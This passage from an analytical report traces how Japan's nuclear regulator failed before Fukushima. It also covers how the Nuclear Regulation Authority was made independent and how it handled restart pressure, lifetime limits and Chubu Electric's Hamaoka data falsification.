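In the spring of 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied the 2002 warning to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated a flood height of up to 15.7 metres. In July, Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method instead of starting work on defences. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Han and colleagues report that the company later admitted it had held back on safety measures because it feared they would spread concern about its existing plants and lead to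 lawsuits and protests.

NISA cannot be blamed for not acting on a number it had not seen, but it had other warnings. At a meeting of its expert panel in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety took no account of the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose tsunami had left sand far inland. NISA accepted the interim report the following month and left tsunamis for the final one. In September TEPCO told NISA officials that a repeat of the Jogan tsunami could reach almost nine metres at the plant. That was too low to reach the reactor buildings but high enough to stop the seawater pumps that cooled the plant. The officials ordered no work, and TEPCO let its own target for the final report slip to 2016.

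The head of NISA's earthquake review office told the government's inquiry that he had wanted the NSC to consider the Jogan tsunami, but that colleagues told him not to pursue it and one warned that he might lose his job. At the time, METI wanted Fukushima's governor to accept fuel containing plutonium in one of the plant's reactors, and one of the governor's conditions was a check of its earthquake safety. Discussing the tsunami could have delayed his consent.

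No similar account survives from the Gulf office of MMS. This one comes from a single witness, who spoke after the disaster and had his own record to defend. But he describes staff keeping a safety question from the outside body meant to review it, while the ministry pursued a goal that the question threatened, which is what critics of joint mandates fear.

### NISA and the staged public meetings

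The government held public meetings to explain its nuclear plans to people living near the plants. In July 2011 two companies disclosed that NISA had asked them to influence such meetings. Chubu Electric said NISA had asked it to fill seats at a 2007 meeting about plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant and to find residents who would ask favourable questions. Chubu encouraged people to attend but refused to arrange the questions. Shikoku Electric described a similar request before a 2006 meeting about its Ikata plant.

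An outside committee appointed by METI confirmed that officials had been involved in staging meetings. In August 2011 the minister announced that he would replace the heads of METI's civil service, its energy agency and NISA.

These requests are the clearest evidence that NISA sometimes did promotional work, although they did not directly make any reactor more dangerous. Its staff had a legitimate reason to attend the meetings, since residents wanted to hear whether the fuel was safe. But a safety regulator gains nothing from an audience that favours the project, while METI needed local consent for it.

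### The IAEA's review of 2007

Four years before the accident, the IAEA reviewed NISA at Japan's request. Ten regulators from nine countries, led by the head of the French authority, spent 25 to 30 June 2007 in Japan with a small IAEA staff. They compared NISA's self-assessment with IAEA standards, interviewed officials and watched an inspection. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit".

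A regulator is required to be "effectively independent" of promoters, and the team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency. It noted that in a conflict the minister "will put priority on safety, as required by law". It suggested that Japanese legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future. In the IAEA's terms, a suggestion is weaker than a recommendation.

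This finding had a large gap because the team judged NISA's independence only from the energy agency, though it named both METI and the agency as promoters of nuclear power. On METI, it relied on the minister's legal duty to put safety first, which left one person to resolve any conflict between safety and promotion. The team's formal recommendation on structure was about the unclear division of work between NISA and the NSC. It also asked NISA to plan its staffing for the long term and to keep its relations with industry "frank and open yet formal".

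In 2007 an IAEA review team thought that Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was already independent enough. In May 2011, after the accident, another IAEA team urged Japan to preserve its regulator's independence "in all circumstances", and The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) wrongly reported that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007.

Japan did little to follow even the mild advice. In 2011 its law still placed NISA under the minister, and by October of that year the government had not asked for the usual follow-up review. A Japanese regulator acknowledged in 2016 that the 2007 team's concern about inspections had led to no action. Morimoto and Sawada contrast this with Sweden. In 1992 steam from an open valve at the Barsebäck plant tore off insulation, which partly blocked the supply to an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety reviews had considered this.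 The head of the Swedish regulator asked his government for an international review of his own agency's competence, and then acted on the results.

### What the three inquiries found

Three inquiries with different members and powers reported in 2012. They agreed that TEPCO and the regulators should have prepared better for a tsunami, but explained the failure differently.

The most critical investigation was by the Diet's Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. It could demand documents and question officials in public. In July 2012 it called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed regulatory capture. According to the commission, TEPCO and the other companies knew much more than the regulators and used this to postpone or weaken new rules. Kurokawa and a co-author later described the failure as one of governance rather than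 technology.

But Kurokawa's foreword to the commission's English edition also blamed Japanese culture, including deference and a reluctance to question authority. He suggested that other Japanese people in the same posts might have done no better. A government can weaken capture by changing who employs the regulators, what they know and where they work next, but they would bring a national habit of deference to a new agency.

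A committee appointed by the cabinet and chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura paid closer attention to what people did during the accident. It found, for example, that staff had wrongly believed Unit 1's emergency cooling was working, and that operators at Unit 3 had shut down a cooling system before they had a replacement. The committee did not set out to assign blame, but it faulted the regulators and TEPCO for treating unlikely disasters as if they could not happen. It wanted both to look for dangers from the standpoint of the people an accident would harm. A chapter of its final report, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, lists the NISA officials and divisions that represented Japan on the IAEA committees for safety standards, so NISA knew international practice and helped write it.

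The third inquiry was private. According to Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank called the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation set it up under Koichi Kitazawa, a former president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. It had no legal powers, and TEPCO's managers declined to be interviewed. The inquiry emphasised a "safety myth" shared by the "nuclear village", the close circle of companies, officials and academics who worked on nuclear power. After years of assuring the public that the plants were safe, the village's members found it hard to propose improvements, because an improvement implied that the plants had not been safe enough. On this explanation, officials could have believed the myth too, without the companies having outwitted them.

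The inquiries also disagreed about the earthquake. The Diet's commission thought the shaking might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, while the government's committee found no sign of serious damage to the main safety equipment. If the Diet's commission was right, a higher sea wall would not have been enough, and NISA's slow checks of earthquake safety mattered more.

### Whether the ministry was to blame

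The record is mixed on whether people in METI made worse decisions than people outside it, which makes the claim that NISA's place in METI caused the failures less convincing.

| Decision | Who made it | Place in government |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the short blackout standard, early 1990s | NSC | Outside METI's predecessor, but the Science and Technology Agency supplied its staff |
| Leave severe accident measures voluntary, 1992 | NSC and METI's predecessor | Both inside and outside the ministry |
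| Postpone tsunami defences, 2008 | TEPCO | Private company |
| Accept an earthquake report without a tsunami check, 2009 | NISA | METI |
| Ask companies to influence public meetings, 2006 and 2007 | NISA | METI |

The first two rows count against a simple version of the claim. The commission Japan had created to be separate from the ministry chose the weak blackout rule, and did not revise it after gaining more staff and a place in the Cabinet Office. This evidence is imperfect because until 2000 the commission's staff worked for an agency that also promoted nuclear technology. Still, moving the regulator out of METI would not by itself have produced a better rule. The last two rows support the claim more strongly, since in those cases NISA's officials had information or tasks that conflicted with METI's plans.

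Weak expertise is the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes regulatory failures caused by a lack of resources, by poor management and expertise, and by capture, and treats most episodes as a mixture. While the government was planning to move nuclear safety to the Environment Ministry, Morimoto and Sawada argued that reorganisation was not urgent. They wanted senior officials who knew nuclear safety and stayed for at least five years. In their view, TEPCO was legally responsible, but the primary responsibility belonged to the regulators, who had been slow to take up new issues and revise old rules.

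Their argument explains the blackout rule better than it explains the events of 2009, when NISA's officials understood that nine metres of water would stop the pumps. It also does not explain the staged meetings, which took no engineering skill. And NISA lacked expertise partly because it was part of METI, which rotated its officials as ministries do and so changed the agency's head every two years.

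However, staff rotation is common throughout the Japanese civil service, and a regulator under the Environment Ministry would have had it too. Morimoto and Sawada therefore wanted the new agency to hire its own staff and to stop managers from returning to their old ministries. Japan had already used a no-return rule when it took financial supervision out of the Ministry of Finance.

The other rival explanation is national policy, much as Carrigan argues for MMS. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 aimed to promote nuclear energy for peaceful use. Japan imported almost all its oil, and after the price shock of 1973 it turned to nuclear power for security. By 2010 reactors supplied 27 per cent of its electricity, and the government planned to raise this to about half by 2030. Polls cited by Katsuta and Suzuki found that 49 per cent of people thought nuclear power necessary in 2010, against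 17 per cent who did not. Japanese law also gave regulators no general power to make existing reactors meet new standards. A regulator in any ministry would have faced the same goals, companies and law.

Policy explains why nobody wanted to reopen old licences better than it explains how a question about the Jogan tsunami could have been dropped inside NISA. With a separate regulator, METI would have had to press its case from outside, and its officials could not have warned the reviewer about his job. It is unclear whether such a regulator would have ordered anything, because Japan had no independent body with the power to stop a reactor before 2012 and so has no earlier case for comparison.

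It is also uncertain whether stricter regulation would have prevented the accident. In a commentary giving their own view in the journal of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, Morimoto and Sawada doubt that a formal requirement to survive longer blackouts would have prevented it, but think it would have led to better inspection of emergency procedures and more reliable work by the operators. The Diet's commission, however, thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the American measures of 2002 and TEPCO had adopted them.

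Japan's Supreme Court considered the same question for the tsunami in June 2022, when evacuees sought compensation from the state. The court ruled three to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that even if the minister had ordered defences based on the 2002 warning, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the predicted wave, and the actual wave was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight, and that the minister should have required this.

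## How Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority was made independent

By August 2011 Japan's government had decided to take NISA out of METI. Politicians took until June 2012 to settle what should replace it, mainly because they disagreed about whether a minister should stay in charge. The cabinet wanted an agency that a minister could lead through an emergency. The opposition wanted a commission that no minister could direct, and it largely got its way.

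### An agency or a commission

On 5 August 2011 Goshi Hosono, the minister handling the crisis, published a tentative plan with two options for a new nuclear safety agency. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Steps to Review an Organization in charge of Nuclear Safety Regulation* (2011), the agency would belong either to the Cabinet Office, with a minister of state at its head, or to the Environment Ministry. Under both options it would take over NISA's safety work, and the Nuclear Safety Commission would shrink to an advisory panel. The planners thought a second check on licences would matter less once the ministry promoting nuclear power no longer issued them. On 15 August the cabinet chose the Environment Ministry.

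Hosono then asked 11 outsiders for advice, among them nuclear engineers, a lawyer, a newspaper's editorial writer and the governor of Shizuoka, whose prefecture hosts the Hamaoka plant. In December 2011 this Advisory Committee for Prevention of Nuclear Accident proposed seven principles:

1. separation of regulation from promotion
2. integration of scattered safety duties
3. crisis management
4. training of specialists
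5. a new style of regulation that keeps up with science
6. transparency
7. openness to foreign knowledge

The committee accepted an agency under the environment minister but wanted a second body to oversee it. The Diet would approve this body's members, who could give guidance to the minister and the agency's head.

The bill that the cabinet sent to the Diet in January 2012 followed this advice. The Japanese government's *Reform of Japan's Nuclear Safety Regulation* (2012) describes an agency of about 480 people with a budget of about 50 billion yen. Regulatory decisions would legally belong to the environment minister, who would delegate them to the agency's head. In April the two main opposition parties, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and New Komeito, submitted a rival bill.

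Japanese law distinguishes between a commission, which makes decisions in its own name, and a council, which can only study questions and advise. In *原子力規制委員会の設置をめぐる議論（特に、行政委員会（いわゆる三条委員会）制度の選択）を振り返る*, a paper looking back on the debate of 2011 and 2012, Toru Ogino (荻野) explains that governing parties usually prefer councils because the minister makes the final decision, and that opposition parties usually prefer commissions for the same reason. For example, after a series of securities scandals, some people wanted an independent securities commission, but in 1992 the government put a council-type body inside the Finance Ministry.

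Ogino also summarises a theory from American political science about this choice. A party in power can control a regulator closely, but if it loses the next election, its rivals inherit those controls. The theory may help to explain why the governing Democratic Party gave way in 2012. It does not explain why the LDP, which won the election that December, had asked for a regulator that its own ministers could not direct.

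The government's argument for its agency was serious, because five commissioners who must meet and vote are poorly suited to a meltdown, when someone has to decide within minutes and work with the police, the armed forces and local governments. The Diet created a commission but made exceptions for emergencies. The chairman may act alone when there is no time to meet, but must report to the next meeting. If the posts of chairman and deputy are both empty during an emergency and the Diet has not voted on a candidate within ten days, the prime minister may appoint a chairman without the Diet's consent, unless one house has already refused.

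Another exception limits the prime minister, who leads the response to a nuclear emergency and can give instructions to ministries, local governments and power companies. Those instructions may not cover the commission's technical judgments about keeping a plant safe, which Ogino calls a major exception to the prime minister's emergency powers. The commission would keep control of engineering decisions even in the kind of crisis in which the government had wanted a minister in command.

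The parties agreed on a merged bill in mid-June, and the upper house passed it by 206 votes to 28 (Dalton, 2012, *Japan Approves Bill To Establish New Regulator*). The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, said the new law gave the regulator more independence than the government had first intended. The vote came about two weeks before the Diet's inquiry into the accident reported. The United States had also announced its reorganisation before its main investigation was finished, but the Diet at least wrote a later review into the law.

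### The commissioners

One purpose of the Act, stated in Article 1, is to solve the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy (Nuclear Regulation Authority translation, 2012). The Diet thus wrote into law that the joint mandate had caused problems, which the US Congress never did for offshore drilling.

The Act replaced METI's minister and NISA's heads, who served only briefly, with a chairman and four commissioners. They decide by majority vote and "shall exercise their authority independently". The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and can dismiss one for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, but not for an unwelcome decision about a reactor. Before dismissing a member, the prime minister must hear the commission's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses.

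Commissioners can serve again, however, so those who want a second term have a reason to stay in the prime minister's favor. Two of the first five commissioners received terms of only two years, and two received three. This staggered later appointments but let the government fill four of the five seats by September 2015. *Japan launches nuclear safety agency* (Yurman, 2012) reported that the first five took office without the Diet's consent. The Act allowed the prime minister to appoint them first and seek consent later.

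Unlike the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Japanese commission has no limit on how many members may belong to one party, although none may hold party office or campaign. Ogino contrasts it with the body that oversees Japan's police, which by law can have no more than two of its five members from the same party and cannot include recent career police officers. He concludes that the Diet cared more about expertise than political balance when it designed the nuclear commission. That was a reasonable response to NISA's dependence on the companies' knowledge, but it meant choosing commissioners from the small group of people who had worked on nuclear power.

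The Act bars anyone who works for or helps to run a nuclear company, or an association of such companies, from serving on the Authority, but it does not cover people who have recently left those jobs. The government closed most of that gap in July 2012 with a guideline, which is easier to change than an act. The guideline, quoted in FoE Japan's *「原子力規制委員会人事案は違法」 弁護士グループが声明発表*, excluded people who had worked for a nuclear company in the previous three years, or who had received more than a set amount from one company in that time.

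The Diet also wanted the public to see any remaining ties between commissioners and the nuclear industry. In its resolution on the Act, published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority as *原子力規制委員会設置等に関する件*, it asked the commission to disclose companies' donations to a commissioner's research, including those from the three years before the appointment. It also called for a ban on such donations during a commissioner's term, and asked the commission to publish how many of a commissioner's former students had gone to work for each nuclear company.

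These limits did not stop the government from appointing Toyoshi Fuketa, a senior manager at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The agency was a public research body that had built a fast breeder reactor and reprocessed spent fuel. A group of anti-nuclear lawyers argued that this made it a nuclear operator and that appointing him would break the government's own guideline. The government told the Diet in the Cabinet Secretariat's *参議院環境委員会における附帯決議に係る情報* that no nominee had personally received research money from nuclear companies since April 2009. It did list joint projects between Fuketa's employer and fuel manufacturers, one of which had paid 900,000 yen towards the research.

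A sum like that is unlikely to have influenced him. The lawyers had a stronger objection to his employer. The rules were written with private companies in mind, but the state had also developed nuclear power. The commission's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had been vice chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that steered nuclear development. The Act does not disqualify people for having promoted nuclear power on behalf of the state.

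### The staff

NISA's officials had been free to return to METI's promotional offices. Hosono's plan of August 2011 already mentioned a "no-return rule" against such transfers. But Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun (*METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*) that the rule would cover only seven senior officials in an agency of 485.

The Act extended the rule to the whole staff, barring every official of the new regulator from transferring to a government body that promotes nuclear energy. METI therefore cannot offer inspectors good posts in return for favourable treatment. An official who moves from METI to the regulator also gives up a career at METI, which probably makes recruitment harder but discourages people from treating the regulator as a brief posting.

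For the first five years, until September 2017, the Act allowed exceptions to the rule on "unavoidable grounds", taking account of an official's motivation and ability. The Diet's resolution asked the government to follow the spirit of the rule as far as possible during those years. The exceptions were probably needed to move hundreds of NISA officials who had not chosen a career in regulation. But they weakened the rule while the new body was writing its standards and most of its staff still had former colleagues in METI.

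A separate provision restricts former staff from taking jobs that would make the public doubt their fairness. It was aimed at *amakudari*, though the Act leaves the details to the government.

The Act also combined safety duties that had been spread among NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and several other parts of government, including the regulation of research reactors and ship reactors. The new commission has one secretariat, whose head takes orders from the chairman. This structure ended the unclear division of work that the IAEA had criticised in 2007. The Act required the government to abolish the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had done some of NISA's inspections, and to move its specialists into the secretariat. The law that did so took effect in March 2014.

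Merging the bodies removed the second opinion on licences. The government's January bill would have partly replaced it with a watchdog proposed by Hosono's advisers, but the Diet dropped the watchdog when it turned the agency into a commission. Katsuta and Suzuki list the lack of an independent body to evaluate the new regulator among the problems the reform left unsolved. This gap matters because independence does not prevent honest mistakes, such as the old commission's weak rule on station blackouts.

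### Meetings in public

The Act requires "thorough disclosure" of the regulator's information, and the commission streams its meetings live. Ogino thinks the commission's structure makes this openness more useful. In a ministry, decisions formally belong to the minister, so outsiders cannot tell which officials argued for what. In the commission, the secretariat makes proposals and the commissioners decide, and the public can watch them disagree.

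But a live stream shows only what is raised at the meeting. One NISA official described pressure to drop the question of the Jogan tsunami, and a broadcast of the old Nuclear Safety Commission's meetings would not have revealed that pressure. The no-return rule protects better against that kind of pressure than live streaming does.

The commission also hoped to end the isolation from foreign regulators that had marked NISA. Oshima, one of the first commissioners and a former member of the Diet's inquiry, reported in *A Fresh Start of Nuclear Safety Regulation and International Perspective* (2013) that Tanaka had agreed in principle to an early new IAEA review. Japan had failed to follow up on its 2007 review.

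### Old reactors

The reform introduced "backfitting", which means applying the latest safety knowledge to plants that already have a licence. NISA had no general power to require this. The reform also made measures against severe accidents compulsory.

Dalton reported that the new commission was to write its standards within ten months and use them to decide whether offline reactors could restart. Backfitting therefore gave companies with idle reactors good reason to finish their safety work quickly, whereas TEPCO had been able to keep its reactors running while it studied the tsunami risk.

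The government also found that the reactor law listed the planned development and use of nuclear energy among both its aims and its tests for a licence. The January proposals removed it from both so that promotion would not influence safety decisions. This is the clearest attempt in either country's reform to deal with goal ambiguity in the law that staff apply every day. The American offshore law kept its competing aims when Interior created BSEE.

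The reform also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a possible extension of up to 20 years. Under the January proposals, an operator seeking an extension had to show that it had assessed the ageing of its plant and had the technical ability to maintain it. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had started commercial operation in March 1971, almost exactly 40 years before the tsunami. The limit protects the public even if the regulator is slow or timid, because a reactor must close at 40 unless the commission approves an extension. But 40 years is a round number that ignores each plant's condition, which gives critics an easy argument for changing the limit.

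### What the Act left open

The new authority opened on 19 September 2012 with a staff of roughly 400 to 500, most of them from NISA, according to Yurman. The Act required the government to improve pay, recruit specialists from universities, companies and abroad, and set up training facilities, all of which take years. Oshima wrote in 2013 that the staff urgently needed strengthening. The people who had accepted TEPCO's reports now worked under new commissioners and stronger laws, but had the same training as before.

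The commission is formally an "external organ" of the Environment Ministry, but the minister has no role in appointing or dismissing commissioners, and the commission submits its annual report to the Diet through the prime minister. No official below the prime minister now has authority over both nuclear promotion and nuclear safety, and the prime minister cannot order the commission to approve a reactor.

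The Act required the government to review this arrangement within three years, in light of the Diet inquiry's report and international standards, and to consider moving the commission to the Cabinet Office. The move would have taken the commission out of the Environment Ministry but brought it closer to the prime minister, who also leads energy policy, so it might not have made the commission more independent. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's translation of the Act as amended to June 2022 still places the commission under the Environment Ministry, with the same rules on appointments and terms.

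The table compares the Japanese commission with BSEE. They differ most in how a government could undo them. A Japanese government could return reactor safety to METI only if the Diet passed a new law. A prime minister with a secure majority could get one passed, but only after a public debate.

| | Nuclear Regulation Authority, from 2012 | BSEE, 2011 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of the Diet | Interior secretary's order |
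| Parent body | Environment Ministry, separate from METI | Interior Department, under the assistant secretary who also oversaw leasing |
| Head's term | Five years, renewable; dismissal for incapacity or misconduct needs the consent of both houses | No fixed term; the secretary could replace the director |
| Staff rules | No transfers to bodies that promote nuclear energy, with exceptions until September 2017 | No ban in the order on moving to the leasing bureau |
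| Ease of reversal | Needs a new act | Needed only a new order, which Burgum signed in July 2026 |

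## The Nuclear Regulation Authority's decisions under pressure to restart reactors

When the NRA opened in September 2012, only two of Japan's reactors were running, and a year later none were. The power companies were paying for imported fuel to replace them. The LDP, which returned to power in December 2012, wanted the reactors restarted too, but no company could restart a reactor until the NRA found that it met new standards. The commissioners' decisions since then are the best test of whether the Diet's safeguards work.

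### Long reviews and new commissioners

The standards took effect in July 2013, and the first applications arrived that month. The time the NRA took over them has varied enormously.

| Reactor | Application | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Permit, September 2014 | 14 months |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Permit, December 2017 | About 4 years |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Rejection, November 2024 | 9 years |
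| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Permit, July 2025 | 12 years |
| Hamaoka 4 | February 2014 | Company withdrew, September 2026 | 12 and a half years |

Companies and LDP politicians complained about the delays. The commissioners could have ended the complaints by accepting weaker evidence, so the long reviews suggest that they resisted the pressure. But a review can also take a long time because the company keeps submitting poor data or the regulator has too few specialists.

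By the summer of 2025 the NRA had approved 18 reactors and rejected one. This ratio overstates the NRA's leniency, because many of the weakest candidates never came before it. Companies have retired 21 of the 54 reactors Japan had in 2011, including ten in Fukushima Prefecture.

The government had its first chance to change the commission in September 2014, when two of the original members finished their two-year terms. One was Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had led the earthquake reviews and pressed companies to raise their earthquake estimates. The government did not reappoint him. It nominated Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, and Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been an officer of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum and accepted money from the industry. Tanaka would probably have failed the previous government's 2012 guideline on industry ties, but the LDP government did not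 apply it. Both houses of the Diet approved him.

The episode shows that a guideline is a weak safeguard, since the next government could ignore it. Ignoring the guideline did not give the LDP a compliant commission, however. Ishiwatari, the other 2014 appointee, later led the review that rejected Tsuruga 2, and he was the only commissioner to vote against longer reactor lifetimes.

In 2015, The Japan Times reported that the NRA's foreign advisers were concerned that the three-year review required by the Act could lead to closer political oversight and a loss of independence. The NRA stayed under the Environment Ministry.

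### The IAEA's reviews of 2016 and 2020

An IAEA team reviewed the NRA in January 2016. It found that the regulator had shown independence and transparency since 2012, but recommended that Japan recruit more competent staff and change the law so that inspectors could move freely around plants. The Diet amended the law in 2017. A follow-up team found in January 2020 that Japan had dealt with most of the recommendations, and a new inspection system began that April.

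The response is a clear improvement on Japan's neglect of the IAEA's 2007 advice. The praise for independence is weaker evidence, because the 2007 team had also called NISA effectively independent. Such teams compare laws, procedures and interviews with IAEA standards, and are not well placed to discover that a company is deceiving the regulator, as one was during both visits.

### A deadline that the NRA enforced

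The 2013 standards require each plant to have a separate facility from which staff can cool the reactor if a terrorist attack, such as a crash by a hijacked aircraft, destroys the main control room. Companies originally had five years, until July 2018, to build it. In 2015 the NRA decided that the five years should start when it approved a plant's detailed construction plan, because the reviews were taking much longer than it had expected.

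By April 2019, companies in western Japan were warning that they would miss the new dates, some by more than two years, and they wanted the NRA to be flexible. The commissioners refused, reasoning that the companies had misjudged the work themselves and that a reactor without the facility after its deadline did not meet the standards. Kyushu Electric had to stop Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new rules, in March 2020, and Sendai 2 two months later. Kansai Electric's Mihama plant had to stop for the same reason, according to Jiji Press.

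The chairman at the time was Toyoshi Fuketa, whose appointment anti-nuclear lawyers had opposed. His background in state nuclear development apparently did not stop him from shutting down reactors solely because their operators had missed a construction deadline.

The NRA was equally strict with TEPCO at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant whose restart mattered most to the company's finances. The regulator had approved units 6 and 7 in 2017, but later learned that a worker had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and that intruder alarms had been out of order. In April 2021 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart, and it lifted the ban only in December 2023.

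### Tsuruga 2

Japan Atomic Power, owned mostly by the big power companies, wanted to restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. The standards forbid important safety equipment above a fault that may move, because the shifting ground could tear the building apart. In May 2013, an expert panel convened by the NRA concluded that a fault running under the reactor was probably active. The company objected, sought a second opinion from its own experts, and applied for a review in November 2015.

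The review stopped twice because of problems with Japan Atomic Power's documents. In 2020 the NRA's staff noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples without saying so, and in 2023 the NRA found more errors. The NRA let the company submit a corrected application instead of rejecting the original on those grounds.

The decision then depended on a second fault, called K, about 300 metres north of the reactor. The company had to show that K had not moved in roughly the past 120,000 years and did not continue under the reactor building. In the summer of 2024 the reviewers concluded that the company had shown neither. Its president asked for more time to collect data, but the commissioners refused. On 13 November 2024 they formally rejected the application, the first rejection under the 2013 standards.

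The NRA decided against Tsuruga 2 because the company had failed to rule out a danger, so the reviewers did not have to prove that the fault was active. NISA had treated uncertainty the opposite way in 2009, when it accepted an earthquake report from TEPCO that postponed the question of tsunamis. Tsuruga 2 is the strongest evidence that the new arrangement changed decisions, although the company was much smaller than TEPCO and the reactor would have supplied only a tiny share of Japan's electricity.

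### The limit on reactor lifetimes

Reactors could operate for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. Years when a reactor stood idle counted toward the limit, so every year of review used up operating time. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government wanted reactors to run longer, and METI planned to stop counting the idle years, which required changing the law that the NRA administered.

METI officials discussed the plan with the NRA's secretariat seven times between July and September 2022, before the commissioners had publicly asked their staff to look at the question. Nobody kept minutes, and the meetings became public only in December, when the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, published leaked material about them.

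The NRA's secretariat replied that the two sides had exchanged information and that its staff had not negotiated over safety rules. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, accepted that the talks had lacked transparency but denied that they had damaged the NRA's independence. The NRA then extended its rules on recording meetings with companies to cover meetings with the ministries that promote nuclear power.

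Since July 2022 the secretariat's three most senior posts had all been held by officials who began their careers at METI or its predecessor. Another former METI official, Masaya Yasui, had led the secretariat from 2017 to 2019, although its first head came from the police. Under the no-return rule, these officials have no career at METI to protect, but they still know people there and may share their view of which requests are reasonable. There is no public evidence that METI gave them orders, and without minutes it is hard to know what else was said.

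In July 2020 the commissioners had already given up their claim to decide the limit, stating that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, on which the NRA should not give an opinion. On this view, the regulator's job is to decide whether a particular reactor is safe at a given age. When METI presented its plan in October 2022, Yamanaka therefore did not oppose removing the limit, and asked his staff to design checks to replace it.

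Under the proposal, any reactor older than 30 years would need an approved plan for managing its ageing, renewed at least every ten years. If the NRA refused to approve the plan, the reactor would have to stop. Defenders could fairly call this stricter than the old system, which had a single decision about extension at 40 years.

On 13 February 2023 the commission approved the proposal by four votes to one. Ishiwatari objected that no new scientific finding made the change necessary and that it did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that if idle time did not count, the longer the NRA spent on a careful review, the older the reactor would be when it ran. Two of the commissioners who voted in favour, Tomoyuki Sugiyama and Nobuhiko Ban, complained that the government's timetable for the bill had rushed them.

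In May 2023 the Diet moved the limit on how long reactors can operate out of the reactor safety law and into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers. METI's minister now approves operation beyond 40 years and decides how much idle time to leave out of the count. A reactor that stood idle for 12 years because of the new standards could run until 72 years after it first started.

The NRA's distinction between policy and safety is defensible, but it leaves out the protection the limit gave against a weak regulator. The new system depends entirely on the NRA's willingness to refuse extensions. Before that system, the NRA had approved every extension beyond 40 years that it ruled on, and in October 2024 it approved a plan for Takahama 1 to run past 50.

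Ishiwatari stayed until his second term ended in September 2024. The law protected him, as the Diet had intended, but did not require his colleagues to agree with him.

### Hamaoka: how the falsification came to light

Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench. The company shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request. Kim reports in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* that the company estimated a restart would save about 260 billion yen a year in power purchases.

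The NRA's reviews centred on the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking that a plant must be able to withstand. After nine years of examination, the NRA accepted a figure of 1,200 gal in September 2023, Xinhua reported (a gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity is about 980 gal). Chubu had told the reviewers that it calculated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how Chubu employees had instead chosen the wave they wanted, then picked the other 19 to make it look closest to the average.

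Whistleblowers could have stopped this years earlier. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that they raised the matter inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. Satoru Katsuno, the president in 2019, knew that the company would not respond to the first complaint. A committee of outside lawyers that later investigated thought he should have been more careful, according to Jiji Press.

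In February 2025 a whistleblower took the information to the NRA instead. Its secretariat interviewed the whistleblower and questioned Chubu in several meetings, and the company admitted the misconduct that December, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). Chubu made it public on 5 January 2026. The NRA had obtained the admission in ten months without exposing its source. After a similar tip about TEPCO in 2000, the ministry then responsible for reactor safety had let the company learn who the informant was, and the case did not become public for two years.

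The commissioners suspended the review within days. They demanded a report by 31 March and sent inspectors to Chubu's headquarters in Nagoya on 26 January. The Straits Times' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* reported that they also discussed revoking the plant's permit. On 1 July the secretariat disclosed that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, and Yamanaka said, "We suspect there was a cover-up" (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*).

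The lawyers' committee published its findings on 14 September. It had examined 225 suspect assessments of ground motion and found misconduct in at least 208. It lacked enough records to judge the other 17. The misconduct had begun by 2012 and may predate the NRA. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who said it perhaps started when Chubu was trying to restart another of its reactors after a 2009 earthquake had shaken it beyond its design limits. Chubu withdrew its applications the day the findings were published, and its president and chairman resigned.

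The committee attributed the misconduct partly to executives who blamed the engineers for delays in the review. According to Jiji Press, the committee also found an in-house "justification theory" that shut out any objection that stood in the way of an early restart. In 2018, the same pressure that had reached NISA through its own ministry fell on the company's engineers instead.

### Why the reviewers had missed it

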